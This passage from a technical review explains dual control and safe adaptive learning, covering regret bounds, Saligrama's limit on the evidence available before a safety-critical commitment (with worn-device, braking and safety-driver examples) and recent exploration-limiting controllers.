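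Their own theorem extends the faster rate to systems where some parameters never become identifiable. The learner starts with a controller known to be stable and adds random noise to it for a number of steps proportional to log T. It then stops adding noise and switches to certainty equivalence, while continuing to update its estimates. If controller identifiability holds, the expected regret grows no faster than log²T. When T is a million steps, √T is 1,000 and log²T is about 190, although the constants on these terms also matter.

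The second theorem in the paper shows that no method can keep its worst-case regret below the order of √T over a family of systems that differ in one number, θ. When θ is zero, the best controller applies no input, which reveals nothing about θ. Errors in θ therefore can't be detected under that controller, but they still worsen performance. The proof compares two systems with θ slightly above and slightly below zero, whose best controllers act in opposite directions. Actions close to the best ones are so small that the learner can't reliably tell which system it has.

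Both systems in that comparison satisfy controller identifiability, so narrowly meeting the condition helps little. The closer a system is to one where the condition fails, the larger the constant in the log²T guarantee. The lower bound has a very small constant. Without an input cost, the bound is 0.00036·√T − 2.4, which stays below zero for the first 44 million steps. The bound is strong evidence about the rate of growth, but it can't be used to predict how much performance a particular system will lose by learning.

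In general, nobody can check the condition before learning, because it depends on the unknown parameters, but prior knowledge sometimes settles whether it holds. Vignola and colleagues simulated a cart that balances a pole, with no cost on the input. The pole's length determines the ratio of a push's effects on the cart and the pole, though not their size, and knowing this ratio guarantees controller identifiability. A learner given the ratio had regret consistent with the log²T bound, while the regret of a learner without it grew visibly faster, so measuring the pole could replace much of the probing in this example.

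### Evidence before an irreversible step

When performance is measured by regret, better performance later can make up for a bad outcome. When an outcome is unacceptable, the safety limits that prevent it also restrict which experiments a learner can run. Saligrama (2026) asks whether the permitted experiments can ever provide enough evidence in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*.

The central idea is commitment, the first action after which the controller could no longer stay safe if some rival account of the world were true. The controller needs evidence against that account before it acts, because evidence from the action itself comes too late to justify it.

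Saligrama's main example is a device that may be healthy or worn. A command of size u earns a reward of u. On a worn device, it also uses θ·u² of a limited heat margin, where θ is the amount of wear. It uses none on a healthy device. After each command, a noisy sensor reports θ·u, so larger commands reveal more about the wear.

Take a margin of 4, wear of 1 and noise variance of 1. While the device might still be worn, the squares of all the commands together can't exceed 4. Each command provides u²/2 nats of evidence, so the total before commitment is at most

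wear × margin / (2 × noise variance) = 1 × 4/2 = 2 nats

Splitting the commands up doesn't help. Four commands of size 1 provide 2 nats, and so do 400 commands of size 0.1.

A controller needs more evidence when the allowed risk is smaller. Saligrama allows a violation with probability 1/T² over T rounds, which is one in a million when T is 1,000. A controller needs about ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats of evidence to commit on nearly every run with a healthy device but on at most one in a million runs with a worn one. If only 2 nats are available, Saligrama's theorem implies that it can commit on at most about 18% of runs with a healthy device.

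If commands can't exceed 1, a healthy device could earn 1,000, but a controller that stays within the limits for a worn one earns at most 63. Averaged over runs with a healthy device, every controller that meets the safety requirement falls at least 770 short. Waiting makes the problem worse, because over a million rounds the evidence required rises to 27.6 nats while the evidence available is still 2 nats.

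Better measurement can help even when waiting longer doesn't. Reducing the noise variance from 1 to 0.14 would raise the available evidence to about 14 nats. Saligrama adds that an ongoing direct measurement of the margin could remove the obstacle.

The obstacle also disappears when a safe experiment can be repeated without using anything up. In another of Saligrama's examples, a vehicle with unknown braking strength approaches a wall. It picks a speed at which even the weakest brakes consistent with the data would stop it in time, then brakes fully and measures the deceleration. If the wall is 50 meters away and the brakes might provide only 4 m/s², the highest safe speed is 20 m/s. If they actually provide 6.25 m/s², the vehicle could approach at 25 m/s, and repeated stops bring its speed close to that. Full braking is both safe and informative, so the regret grows only about as fast as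 √(T·log T).

### A supervisor who always steps in early

Saligrama's paper is about automatic controllers, but its argument also suggests a limit on what a very careful supervisor can learn. Suppose a safety driver brakes whenever the car is 3 seconds from hitting a pedestrian. A sound car would have braked by itself at 2 seconds, and a faulty one would not have braked at all. If the two behave identically until the driver takes over, no number of takeovers provides evidence about which kind of car it is. Leaving the car alone would settle the question, but a faulty car would hit the pedestrian.

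In this example, a supervisor who waited slightly longer would also learn nothing. Waiting until 2.5 seconds adds risk, but the two cars still behave identically up to that point. The driver can see a difference only by waiting until just after the 2-second mark, and whether that is acceptable depends on how quickly the driver can still stop the car.

Early intervention is less of an obstacle if the fault is detectable sooner, perhaps because the faulty car approaches a little faster. Suppose each approach then provides 0.01 nats. The driver can end every approach safely and wait for the next, so collecting 13.8 nats would take about 1,400 approaches. This resembles the braking example, in which the opportunities to gather information don't run out.

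Developers can estimate which of these situations they are in by comparing sound and deliberately faulty versions of the learner in a simulator, using only data from before a takeover. If no measurement from that period distinguishes the versions, no amount of supervised driving can justify removing the supervisor. Developers then have to get evidence elsewhere, such as on a test track, or keep the supervisor.

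### Recent controllers that limit exploration

Recent dual controllers differ in how they decide when to explore. Rantzer's controller assumes the worst, within known limits, about the disturbances and the unknown effect of the input, b. It guarantees that the expected total cost is at most a fixed multiple of the total squared disturbance. It uses certainty equivalence when the data are sufficient and otherwise adds a random component to the input. Randomness helps because the sign of b may be unknown, and a fixed linear controller can't guarantee stability in an unstable system with this uncertainty.

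In a simulation of such a system, the controller did nothing for three steps because exploring wasn't yet worthwhile. It then randomized its input for one step and quickly learned b. A cautious controller could have stayed inactive as its uncertainty grew, but Rantzer's rule requires larger inputs, on average, as an unstable state moves further from zero. The method handles only one input and assumes that the system's behavior without input is known. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025), an earlier paper by Rantzer, leaves more of that behavior unknown but assumes that the effect of the inputs is known except for its sign.

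These guarantees concern total cost and don't prevent the state from crossing a particular line. Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, treat safety as a separate test. Their planner first computes a backup route that is safe for every parameter value still considered possible. It then generates informative detours that rejoin the route, and discards any that might be unsafe. A detour must also satisfy

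cost so far + cost of the backup from here + extra cost of the detour ≤ budget

If the vehicle has used 40 of a budget of 100 and the backup needs another 50, a detour can add at most 10. Among the detours that pass, the planner picks the one with the largest predicted reduction in uncertainty, after discounting longer detours. If none passes, it follows the backup.

A budget is easier to interpret than a weight on information, such as ρ in the rule above, because it limits the loss directly. Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, add that a weighted objective may keep rewarding reductions in uncertainty after they stop improving the mission. Their newer version also covers cases, such as a racing car on a track with unknown grip, where the planner can only estimate safety by sampling possible parameters and disturbances.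 This sampling-based check allows a small chance of failure, and it is only as good as the assumed range and distribution of the samples.

Baltussen and colleagues consider systems whose unknown part has no fixed formula. Their controller models that part with a Gaussian process, which estimates an unknown function and the uncertainty at each point. The controller can steer toward states where the uncertainty is high, while a contingency plan ensures that it can still meet its constraints. This guarantee depends on a known bound on the combined effect of the unknown dynamics and the disturbances.

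The limit that Saligrama describes applies to all of these methods. If a worn device and a healthy one look almost the same under every safe command, a planner like the one Naveed and colleagues propose will keep to its backup and reject the commands that would exploit a healthy device. Allowing a larger loss of performance would not change this, because the commands fail the safety test before the planner considers their effect on performance.
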